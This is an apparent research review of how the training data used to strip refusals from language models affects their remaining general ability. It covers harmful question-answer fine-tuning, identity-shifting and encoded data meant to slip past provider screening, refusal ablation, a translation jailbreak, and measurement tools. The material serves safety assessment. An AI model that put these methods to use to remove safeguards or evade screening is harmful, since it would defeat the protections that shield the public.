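# How the composition of safety-removal training data affects the helpfulness a model retains

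## Safety training, its removal and the measurement of retained helpfulness

Safety removal is further training that stops a language model from refusing harmful requests. It can be deliberate or a side effect of adapting the model to a harmless purpose. In both cases, the training can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks such as summarising a document or solving an equation. The size of this loss varies widely, and the content of the training data is one suspected reason.

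### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine the text it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, but the resulting "base model" is poor at conversation. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes ten responses from the base version of Llama-3-1B, a small open model from Meta, nine of which continued the user's text instead of replying to it.

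Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers, then usually let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, which is called reinforcement learning. Safety training uses the same two techniques to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In practice, the stages overlap. For example, Llama-2-7b-Chat, the open model studied in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), got its guardrails from instruction training and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data.

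Models therefore learn to refuse late in training, and this seems to leave their earlier learning in place. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama-3 models of several sizes. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology hardly changed, so the original models already had the knowledge it tests.

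### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Each example joins a request to a completion, the answer that the model learns to imitate. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ denotes the original weights and Δθ the change to them. Each of the m examples has a standing instruction s that precedes the conversation, a user's request u and a completion a. Training adjusts Δθ to make the completions as probable as possible, given the requests.

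The sum covers only the m examples, so no term rewards the model for keeping its refusals or its arithmetic, and training can damage either without penalty. This loss of earlier skills or habits when a model trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues offer it as one possible reason why even harmless data can erode refusals; another is a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of the earlier behaviour into the new training data.

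Refusal ablation also suppresses refusals, but it edits the model's weights directly and uses no training examples. This makes it a useful comparison, because the model has no new completions to imitate, good or bad.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and alter them on their own machines. Nobody screens the training data, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any filters that come with the model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can use the altered copy but never gets its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only setting they could control was the number of passes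 through the data. A provider can inspect the uploaded file and reject it, which gives an attacker a reason to disguise it.

Research on safety removal compares five main kinds of data:

- Harmful question-answer pairs join a harmful request to a compliant answer.
- Identity-shifting data contain nothing harmful, and teach the model to see itself as an obedient agent.
- Ordinary instruction data consist of everyday requests and answers, which people use to make a model more useful with no thought of its refusals.
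- Mixtures combine harmful examples with ordinary ones, or with examples of safe behaviour.
- Encoded data carry harmful content in a disguised form that a provider's screening may miss.

### Why the size of the loss matters

An open model's refusals are weak evidence about the harm it could do, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that assessors should judge an open model by the capability a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, and should disregard how it behaves at release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety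 Research Priorities* (2026) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's own open models, also call for this.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on long-form biology questions. The release version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. After the team trained away the refusals and gave the model further training in biology, it scored above the human experts.

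How dangerous a model is after its safety training is removed depends on how much of its ability it keeps. Serious damage to that ability would leave the attacker with a willing but incompetent assistant, so some protection would remain even after the model stopped refusing. But removal does not always do such damage. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to near zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They worked at a leading laboratory with its own training software, though, and an attacker with a small file of examples may not do as well.

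The choice of removal data also matters to assessors. If a team removes a model's safety training clumsily, its tests will partly measure the damage it caused, and it will underestimate the worst case that a more careful attacker could achieve.

Hossain and colleagues build this concern into their definition of a successful attack. They tampered with 21 open models in nine ways, trying many training configurations for most combinations of model and method. They counted a result only if the model's score on a general test had fallen by no more than a tenth. When they dropped that condition and picked the configuration with the highest harmfulness score, some of the selected models had lost much of their general ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent on the general test.

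### Retained helpfulness and its instruments

Retained helpfulness is a model's score on ordinary tasks after the change, divided by its score on the same tasks before. A model that falls from 60 to 54 has a retained helpfulness of 0.9, the lowest that Hossain and colleagues allow. Their damaged Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18, so it retained about 0.31.

Even that figure overstates how much helpfulness the model retains, because the test has ten answer options per question and blind guessing earns about 10 per cent. Subtracting those 10 points from both scores gives 8/49, or 0.16. On a test with four options, guessing earns 25 per cent and the distortion is larger. A fall from 60 to 45 gives a raw ratio of 0.75, but only 20 of the original 35 points above chance remain, a ratio of 0.57. For this reason, ratios from different tests are not interchangeable.

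Multiple-choice tests are the most common measure of retained helpfulness. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, more questions that require reasoning, and 14 subject areas. Both take little compute to run and are easy to score, but a low score can combine wrong answers with answers in the wrong format. One model in the *TamperBench* study, a version of Llama-3-8B with extra protection against tampering, scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. It omitted the required answer letter from 22 per cent of its responses, so the scoring program could not mark them. Using a language model as a more lenient marker raised the score to 24 per cent. Wrong answers accounted for the rest of the gap to the unprotected model, which scored about 45 per cent.

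Sampling error also complicates the measurement. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. A score of 45 per cent on 560 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as the permitted drop of one tenth, or 4.5 points. Using the same questions before and after safety removal reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a reported loss of two or three points on a test of this size is still very weak evidence of a real decline.

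Judged tests are closer to how people use a chat model. In MT-Bench, the model answers open-ended, multi-turn questions on subjects from writing to coding, and GPT-4 rates the answers on a ten-point scale. These ratings reflect vagueness and confusion that multiple-choice answers cannot show. However, they are the opinion of another model, which its provider may change or withdraw. Unlike counts of correct answers, ratings also don't measure amounts, so although a fall from 8 to 6 gives a ratio of 0.75, it does not mean the model has become three-quarters as useful.

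Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge, but they cover a narrower range of work. IFEval contains 541 prompts with constraints that a program can verify, such as a length limit. Coding tests run the model's program to check whether it works, and mathematics tests compare the model's final answer with the known one.

The benchmarks agree fairly well, on the evidence of Hossain and colleagues, who compared them across 48 combinations of model and attack. In 28 of these, MMLU-Pro had fallen by a tenth or more, and in 79 to 89 per cent of those cases IFEval, MT-Bench, a mathematics test and a coding test had each fallen by at least as much. Hossain and colleagues take this as support for using MMLU-Pro alone. However, the comparison starts from cases in which MMLU-Pro had already dropped, so it does not show whether other scores can fall while MMLU-Pro holds steady. Dombrowski and colleagues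 found that multiple-choice scores can hide a loss in the quality of written answers. A claim that safety removal did not reduce helpfulness is therefore much weaker if it rests on multiple-choice questions alone.

### Willing is not the same as able

To give a useful answer to a harmful request, a model must be willing to answer and able to answer well. Early research often measured only willingness. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering without any change to its weights. One published jailbreak translated the request into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported success in 43 per cent of attempts against GPT-4. They counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4 did not refuse. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

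Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions in six categories and a scoring rule that covers both halves of the problem:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model records whether each answer is a refusal (1) or not (0) and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The two grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then averaged. For example, grades of 4 and 3 become 0.75 and 0.5, for a score of 0.625. A refusal scores zero, as does a nonsensical answer that complies with the request.

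StrongREJECT's marker agrees well with human raters. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses and compared several automatic methods with them. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was, if anything, negatively correlated with the human ranking. StrongREJECT had almost no average bias, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

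A StrongREJECT score reflects both how often a model refuses and how good its answers are, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean stronger safeguards. In the *TamperBench* study, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate, 12 and 10 per cent respectively, but the smaller model gave worse answers.

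StrongREJECT cannot be used to measure retained helpfulness, which is a model's score after the change divided by its score before. A well-trained model scores close to zero on harmful questions because it refuses them, and the gpt-oss result of 0.0 would make the denominator zero. Researchers therefore measure retained helpfulness on harmless tasks, which the original model usually answers. If the original model wrongly refuses a few of these, removing its refusals will raise the score, and the ratio may rise above 1 with no gain in ability. Dombrowski and colleagues guard against this in their multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters, which gives a usable answer even if the model is inclined to refuse.

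It remains an assumption that a model's performance on harmless tasks indicates its performance on harmful ones. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on related benign questions. With compliance of 90 per cent and accuracy of 70 per cent, the estimate would be 0.63. They concede that the estimate will be too high if models are less able to answer dangerous questions than the benign ones used in their place.

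## Theory: why the training data should matter

Fine-tuning makes a model's answers more like those in the training examples, so the loss of helpfulness should depend on how much those answers differ from the ones the model already gives. It does this by changing weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so the loss should also depend on what the examples leave out. Theory is much less clear about how large the loss will be. Researchers who regard refusal as a superficial habit expect safety removal to reduce helpfulness hardly at all, while research on forgetting gives reasons to expect a substantial loss.

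### The fine-tuning loss and distribution mismatch

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The fine-tuning loss L is the negative log-probability of the completions, so each token adds its own negative log-probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore corrects the model most on tokens it gave a low probability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the correction at each position as the difference between the model's prediction and the distribution in the data. Where the two agree, the average correction is zero.

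Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the disagreement between two distributions. For data that follow a distribution q and a model that follows p, it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two phrasings with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, while the training data use them with frequencies 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the data from the model is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The average loss on these data is 1.03 nats, which is the sum of this divergence and the entropy of the data, the 0.50 nats of unpredictability that no model can remove. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity. Because the entropy is constant, lowering the loss means lowering the divergence, and a model that fits these data perfectly will use the phrasings with probabilities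 0.2 and 0.8.

The raw loss is a poor measure of distribution mismatch, the gap between the answers in the data and those the model would have written. If the model wrote the data itself, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, but the loss is still 0.61 because the model cannot predict the results of its own random sampling. Individual examples still change the weights, but the changes cancel out over many examples.

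### Compliance and wording

Safety removal always involves some mismatch, because a model that refuses harmful requests would mostly have written refusals. If every completion in the data complies, and the original model complies with probability c, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{c}+D\big(q_{\text{wording}}\,\|\,p_{\text{wording}}\big)$$

The second term compares the wording of the compliant answers in the data with that of the model's own compliant answers. If the model complies 2 per cent of the time, the first term is 3.9 nats and counts once per answer, while differences in wording add up over every token. At 0.05 nats per token, a modest figure invented for illustration, a 300-token answer would add 15 nats. Most of the mismatch in harmful question-answer pairs could therefore come from their style rather than their harmfulness.

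In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a related result. Among all distributions whose answers meet some yes-or-no criterion, the one closest to the original model consists of that model's own answers that meet it. The wording term in the formula above is then zero. They also trained models on new tasks and compared each model's divergence from its original, measured on the new task's inputs, with its forgetting, measured as losses on unrelated tests. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 per cent in language models. In the small network, no measure of weight change accounted for more than 58 per cent.

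This is the best empirical reason to expect authorship to matter, but the link is not firmly established. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that they have no mechanism for it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two larger models and found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination. Starting with zero mismatch may also not be enough to prevent forgetting, since Chen and colleagues saw it even when the starting model had written the answers. This is possibly because the model changes during training, so the answers no longer quite match what it would write.

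### Drift on inputs that the data leave out

Helpfulness depends on how a model responds to ordinary requests, which may not appear in the training data, so a large divergence on harmful requests is not in itself a loss of helpfulness. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a proof that the KL divergence on an old task's own inputs limits the damage to that task. For a score between 0 and 1, the inequality behind the proof gives

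$$\text{fall in average score}\ \le\ \sqrt{D/2}$$

where D is the divergence over whole answers. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a fall of at most 0.10, and one of 0.5 nats a fall of up to 0.50. These are ceilings. A model can reword all its answers, and so diverge a great deal, without getting any of them wrong.

Training on harmful pairs alone does nothing to keep this divergence small. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse an extreme case. They treat the model as a blend of an old behaviour, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1 − β. If the two never produce the same output and the training data contain only the new behaviour, the loss includes the term ln(1/(1 − β)), which falls from 0.69 when β is 0.5 to 0.11 when β is 0.1, and reaches zero only when the old behaviour has gone. Training therefore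 drives β to zero, even if the model had learned the old behaviour perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when β equals λ.

The blend contains only outputs, however, and no requests. A real language model can respond differently to a request for a weapon than to a request for a summary. The result therefore explains why forgetting happens and why replay helps, but its forecast of total collapse is not realistic for a model that has learned to answer harmful questions.

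The case for replay also holds for a single training step. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) gives a condition under which mixing in enough old data makes a harmful step harmless. For example, if a step on the new data would worsen an old task by one unit and an equal step on the old data would improve it by four, a mixture with one fifth old data leaves the old task unchanged. The argument applies only to small steps, and only if training on the old data improves the old task.

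That last condition matters for safety removal because developers seldom publish their original training data. Marek and colleagues found that a model's own output can replace the missing data, whereas ordinary training on text from a different source made forgetting worse in one experiment. They suggest that the model had to learn the outside text as a new distribution. An instruction dataset from another source may therefore be a poor form of replay, even if its contents are harmless and useful.

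### The 2025 analysis of safety-capability trade-offs

The most direct formal treatment of data similarity concerns the opposite problem. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a developer who wants to teach a model a new task without losing its safety training. The developer lacks the original safety data and uses a proxy, a substitute dataset, alongside the task data:

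$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{proxy}}(\theta)$$

A larger λ gives more weight to safety. The analysis assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent each target distribution exactly. It describes the exact solution, which real training only approximates.

The first result concerns the safety gap, the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss possible. Its upper bound is a sum of terms of the following orders:

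$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\;+\;\text{difference in requests}\;+\;\text{difference in answers}$$

The proxy can differ from the original safety data in its questions and in its answers. Total variation, which is 0.5 in the example of the two phrasings, measures both differences, and KL divergence is a further measure of the difference in answers. A proxy therefore protects the model better if its questions and answers are both similar to those in the original data.

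The second result concerns the capability gap, defined in the same way for the new task:

$$G_{\text{task}}\ \le\ \lambda\sum_{x\ \text{in both}}\hat{D}(x)\;D\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

Here D̂(x) is the frequency of request x in the proxy data, and the two μ's are the distributions of answers in the proxy and task data. Only requests that occur in both datasets contribute to the sum, and they contribute more if the answers conflict. With no shared requests, the bound is zero and the model can in principle satisfy both aims. This assumes the model has enough capacity for both. Marek and colleagues show that small models trained on very large amounts of text may lack that capacity, and then have to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

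Chen and colleagues tested the results on Llama-2-7B. They trained it first on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and then on other data. Two of their proxies contained the same requests, with answers by GPT-4 in one and by an older OpenAI model in the other. The GPT-4 version preserved the earlier training better at every positive value of λ. Among the new tasks, code editing had the smallest capability gap, as the theory predicts, because it overlaps little with Orca's general requests.

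These tests used Orca, an ordinary instruction dataset, in place of safety data. They therefore show how well a model keeps earlier training in general but provide no evidence about refusals, which makes them slightly more relevant to retained helpfulness than the paper's title suggests. The proofs do not depend on the subject of the data either, so they can also be applied with helpfulness as the behaviour to preserve, compliance with harmful requests as the new task, and ordinary instructions as the proxy. On this reading, mixing in ordinary data should protect helpfulness, and should work best if the answers resemble those in the model's original training.

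This is still an argument by analogy, because Chen and colleagues did not study safety removal. They also measured gaps in loss, which may not match gaps in test scores, and helpfulness covers far more kinds of request than any proxy could. If a dataset contains only harmful pairs, λ is zero, so the term 1/λ is unbounded and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, apply the same bound to safety examples that the model itself generates. They split the mismatch between these examples and the original safety data into a mismatch in requests and a mismatch in answers, and argue that the mismatch in answers is small because the model was earlier trained to give those answers. When such examples make up a tenth of the data, λ is only one ninth, so the guarantee is weak, although a tenth was enough to reduce harmful answers in their experiments. They too aimed to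 preserve safety.

### Refusal as a thin layer

If safety training changed only a little of the model's behaviour, undoing it should also change only a little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for this view. It compares safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on a set of harmful answers. The probabilities that the two versions gave to each token differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of test requests. Forcing its answers to begin with a short apology and refusal cut that to 2.1 per cent.

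Safety removal followed the same pattern. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful pairs, the opening tokens had the largest losses and changed the most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. It rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. This fits the equations of Huang and colleagues, in which the speed of change depends on the probability of a safe answer times that of an unsafe one. The product is about 0.015 for a model that is safe 98.5 per cent of the time, and 0.25 for one at even odds. The idea that other skills survive is an inference from how little of each answer had to change.

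In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of refusals to the small amount of data used to train them. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, and prove that adding a small new dataset worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to the older dataset's size. If one older dataset is a thousand times larger than another, its compression worsens by about a thousandth as much. Models see far more pretraining data than safety data, so further training should remove refusals long before it removes knowledge. The theorem assumes idealised datasets and a model trained on all of them together, whereas developers train in stages.

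The same argument applies to helpfulness. Instruction training also uses little data compared with pretraining, so a model's helpful behaviour could be nearly as fragile as its refusals. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that strong performance can take megabytes or gigabytes of extra instructions to extract from a model after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after the later stages. If those stages mainly make existing abilities easy to reach, further training might make them hard to reach again. Scores on tests of knowledge would then hold up better than scores on tests of conversation or instruction following. But the later stages do not seem equally superficial for every skill. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a simple component extracted from aligned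 models was enough to make base models safe, but left them behind the aligned models in mathematics and truthfulness.

Refusal is also more complex inside the model than the word "layer" suggests. Researchers often represent it as a single direction in the model's internal activity, which refusal ablation removes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in gpt-oss-20b, removing the best single direction reversed only 4 per cent of refusals while keeping the answers coherent. Removing another direction stopped 88 per cent of refusals but made the text incoherent. These results are evidence against the idea that a single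 direction controls refusal in every model, but weaker evidence against the idea that training can easily remove refusal, since training can alter many directions at once.

Training on harmless data can also weaken safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety depends on a few directions in the weights, along which small changes do great damage. Training on an unrelated task may avoid these directions at first and later curve into them. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by at least 16. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless examples broke safety to a similar degree whether they were chosen at random, for conflicting most with safety or for conflicting least, which suggests that the choice of harmless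 examples may hardly matter. Together, the papers suggest that many kinds of data can remove refusals, but they do not show which kinds also damage helpfulness.

### Narrow training and general skill

The opposing view starts from evidence that specialised training often harms other abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. The training data covered mathematics, coding or estimating the nutritional content of meals, and contained nothing harmful. Scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. The mathematics models fell from 90.6 to 50.2 per cent on a multilingual arithmetic test, a retained helpfulness of 0.55. Before training, the nutrition models recognised 98.8 per cent of requests that had nothing to do with food. Afterwards, they recognised 22.6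 per cent, and one answered a greeting with an amount of carbohydrate.

These losses are an imperfect guide to safety removal. The mathematics models learned a lot, rising from 11.3 to 56.0 per cent on a competition test, whereas a model may need to learn almost nothing to stop refusing. The nutrition models' errors also look more like a misplaced habit than lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work by Kotha and colleagues with a similar interpretation, that fine-tuning biases the model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying ability in place. Such a model is as unhelpful to its user as one that has lost the ability, but further training or a different prompt might bring the ability back.

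Whether fine-tuning harms a model's habits or its abilities may depend on the amount of training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training, as random changes to the weights accumulated. A model trained on two languages and then on one of them behaved similarly. Neither experiment involved refusals or a full-sized assistant, so the timescales may not carry over to safety removal, but it is a useful hypothesis that habits change before abilities there too.

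### Predictions

The two accounts lead to different expectations about each property of the data.

| Property of the data | If refusal is a thin layer | If narrow training damages general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Harmful pairs, identity-shifting data and ordinary instructions all cost little | Uniform data cost more than varied data, harmful or not |
| Authorship | Small effect, because only the opening tokens need to change | Large effect, because another author's wording differs throughout the answer |
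| Mixing | Ordinary data have little helpfulness to protect; examples of refusal hinder removal | Ordinary data reduce the loss if they resemble the model's earlier answers |
| Dose | Refusals disappear within a few updates, at almost no cost | The loss keeps growing after refusals have gone |

Both columns could be right for different amounts of training. If the results of Luo and colleagues carry over, a short course of training would remove refusals with little loss of ability, and a long one would begin to erode ability. Comparing a hundred harmful pairs with tens of thousands of ordinary instructions would then reveal little about the effect of the type of data, because the amount of training also differs.

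If the overlap result of Chen and colleagues again applies by analogy, identity-shifting data could damage everyday helpfulness more than harmful pairs do, even though they contain no harmful content. Identity-shifting data attach unusual answers to harmless requests, so they compete directly with the model's normal way of answering such requests. Harmful pairs mostly involve requests that an ordinary user never makes.

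The theories make conflicting predictions about encoded data. A model would almost never write an encoded answer unprompted, so the mismatch between the training data and its usual output is very large, and learning the code takes additional training. Both facts suggest a large loss of helpfulness. However, encoded requests look nothing like ordinary ones, so a model with spare capacity could in principle learn to answer them without changing how it handles plain text.

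## Before-and-after tests on small sets of harmful questions and answers

The belief that safety removal barely reduces a model's helpfulness goes back to a 2023 experiment. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Shadow Alignment*, 2023) trained eight chat models on 100 harmful question-answer pairs and compared each with its original version. Nearly all the refusals disappeared, while average scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. Other teams soon ran similar before-and-after tests on larger models. All of these models are now far behind the frontier, so the results are mainly of historical interest as the first evidence for the claim.

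### The shadow-alignment study

The eight models came from five organisations: Meta (Llama-2), the Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon), the Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM), Baichuan, and the Large Model Systems Organization (Vicuna). Each had about 7 or 13 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used an older OpenAI model to write the answers in the training pairs, partly because they expected machine-written text to damage a model's abilities less.

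After training, the team asked each model 200 new questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects that the training pairs left out. The violation rate, the share of these questions that a model answered instead of refusing, was between 0 and 25.5 per cent for the original models and between 98 and 99.5 per cent for the altered ones. Although all the training pairs were in English, the altered Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 98.5 per cent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. This fits the view of refusal as a thin layer, since a hundred examples were enough to change how the models responded to subjects and languages absent from the training pairs.

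The answers contained harmful content, not just agreement to help. Human annotators rated 76 per cent of those from the altered Llama-2-13B-Chat as extremely harmful and only 2 per cent as doing little harm, but they did not check whether the instructions would work.

Yang and colleagues measured ordinary ability with six tests. MMLU tests factual knowledge, GSM8K tests school-level mathematics, and BBH (Big-Bench Hard) contains 23 difficult reasoning tasks. TyDiQA contains questions in 11 languages, BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

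| Model | Violation rate, before → after (%) | Average of six tests, before → after | Retained helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 → 98.5 | 47.2 → 47.3 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 → 99.5 | 55.8 → 55.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5 → 99.0 | 35.0 → 35.6 | 1.02 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0 → 99.0 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 1.06 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 18.0 → 98.0 | 49.1 → 48.4 | 0.99 |
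| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 19.0 → 99.5 | 57.1 → 57.5 | 1.01 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.0 → 99.5 | 49.5 → 48.5 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.0 → 98.5 | 55.1 → 55.0 | 1.00 |

No model lost more than a point on average, and half of them gained. On these figures alone, safety removal looks free.

### What the averages conceal

Falcon's average rose by 0.6 points, but its score on BBH, a reasoning test, fell from 27.2 to 20.8, a retained helpfulness of 0.76. Gains of more than four points each on PIQA and TyDiQA offset the fall. InternLM's BBH score rose from 20.6 to 26.1. Baichuan 2-7B's rose from 35.7 to 43.6, but it lost 6.3 points on PIQA and 4.7 on TyDiQA.

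These swings are too large to be sampling error. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give the usual margin of error for a score s, written as a fraction, on a test with N questions:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

Falcon's BBH score fell by 6.4 points. BBH has 6,511 questions, so the margin of error is about 1.1 points either way on Falcon's original score and about 1.5 on the difference between its two scores. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of those models' BBH scores averaged 0.87 points, also much smaller than the changes in Falcon, InternLM and Baichuan.

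Even a real change in the BBH score may reflect a change in answer formatting rather than reasoning ability, because BBH counts a final answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Yang and colleagues did not separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

Falcon is also a poor test of whether ability survives, because it had little to begin with. It started at 26.0 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, and answered fewer than 4 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly. Scores this low can stay flat even if training does considerable damage.

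### Conversation and categories of harm

Yang and colleagues also compared the original and altered models on 780 ordinary prompts from four collections. GPT-4 chose the better of the two answers to each prompt, and a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, scored each answer from 0 to 1. Neither method showed an obvious difference between the original and altered models. On one collection, GPT-4's choices agreed with a human annotator's 95 per cent of the time.

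These tests are better evidence of a chat assistant's helpfulness than multiple-choice scores, but they would miss a small decline. The largest collection has 300 prompts, so a model could easily win anywhere from 44 to 56 per cent of comparisons against an equally good one.

In a further experiment on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the team kept the number of training pairs at 100 but drew them from two, four, eight or ten categories of harm. A score labelled "human preference" fell from 0.977 with two categories to 0.975 with four, 0.966 with eight and 0.961 with ten. At first sight, covering more categories of harm seems to reduce helpfulness slightly.

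The decline is weak evidence that the model became less helpful. The questions were harmful ones from the held-out test set, so the score does not measure performance on ordinary work. The score also came from the reward model, which predicts human ratings and may give lower scores to more harmful answers. A separate harmfulness score rose over the same four steps, from 0.0138 to 0.0153. The decline was only 0.015, and Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how much the score varies by chance.

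### Had safety training restricted the models?

Several models improved on BBH or BoolQ after losing their safety training. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have restricted the models' abilities and that their method restored them.

The only source cited here is *The Poison of Alignment* (2023), in which Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a collection of conversations, once with the refusals left in and once without them. The version trained without refusals scored 49.3 on MMLU, against 45.6 for the other, and 28.1 against 22.6 on DROP, a reading test. On BBH the gap was only 1.4 points. The paper's most striking figure, a 33 per cent advantage in coding, amounts to five more correct solutions on a test of 164 problems.

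Taking out the refusals removed about a third of the data, so the two versions differed in both the amount and the content of their training. More importantly, Bekbayev and colleagues never removed refusals from a finished model. They found that refusals in the training data can lower some scores, but not whether later training can raise them again.

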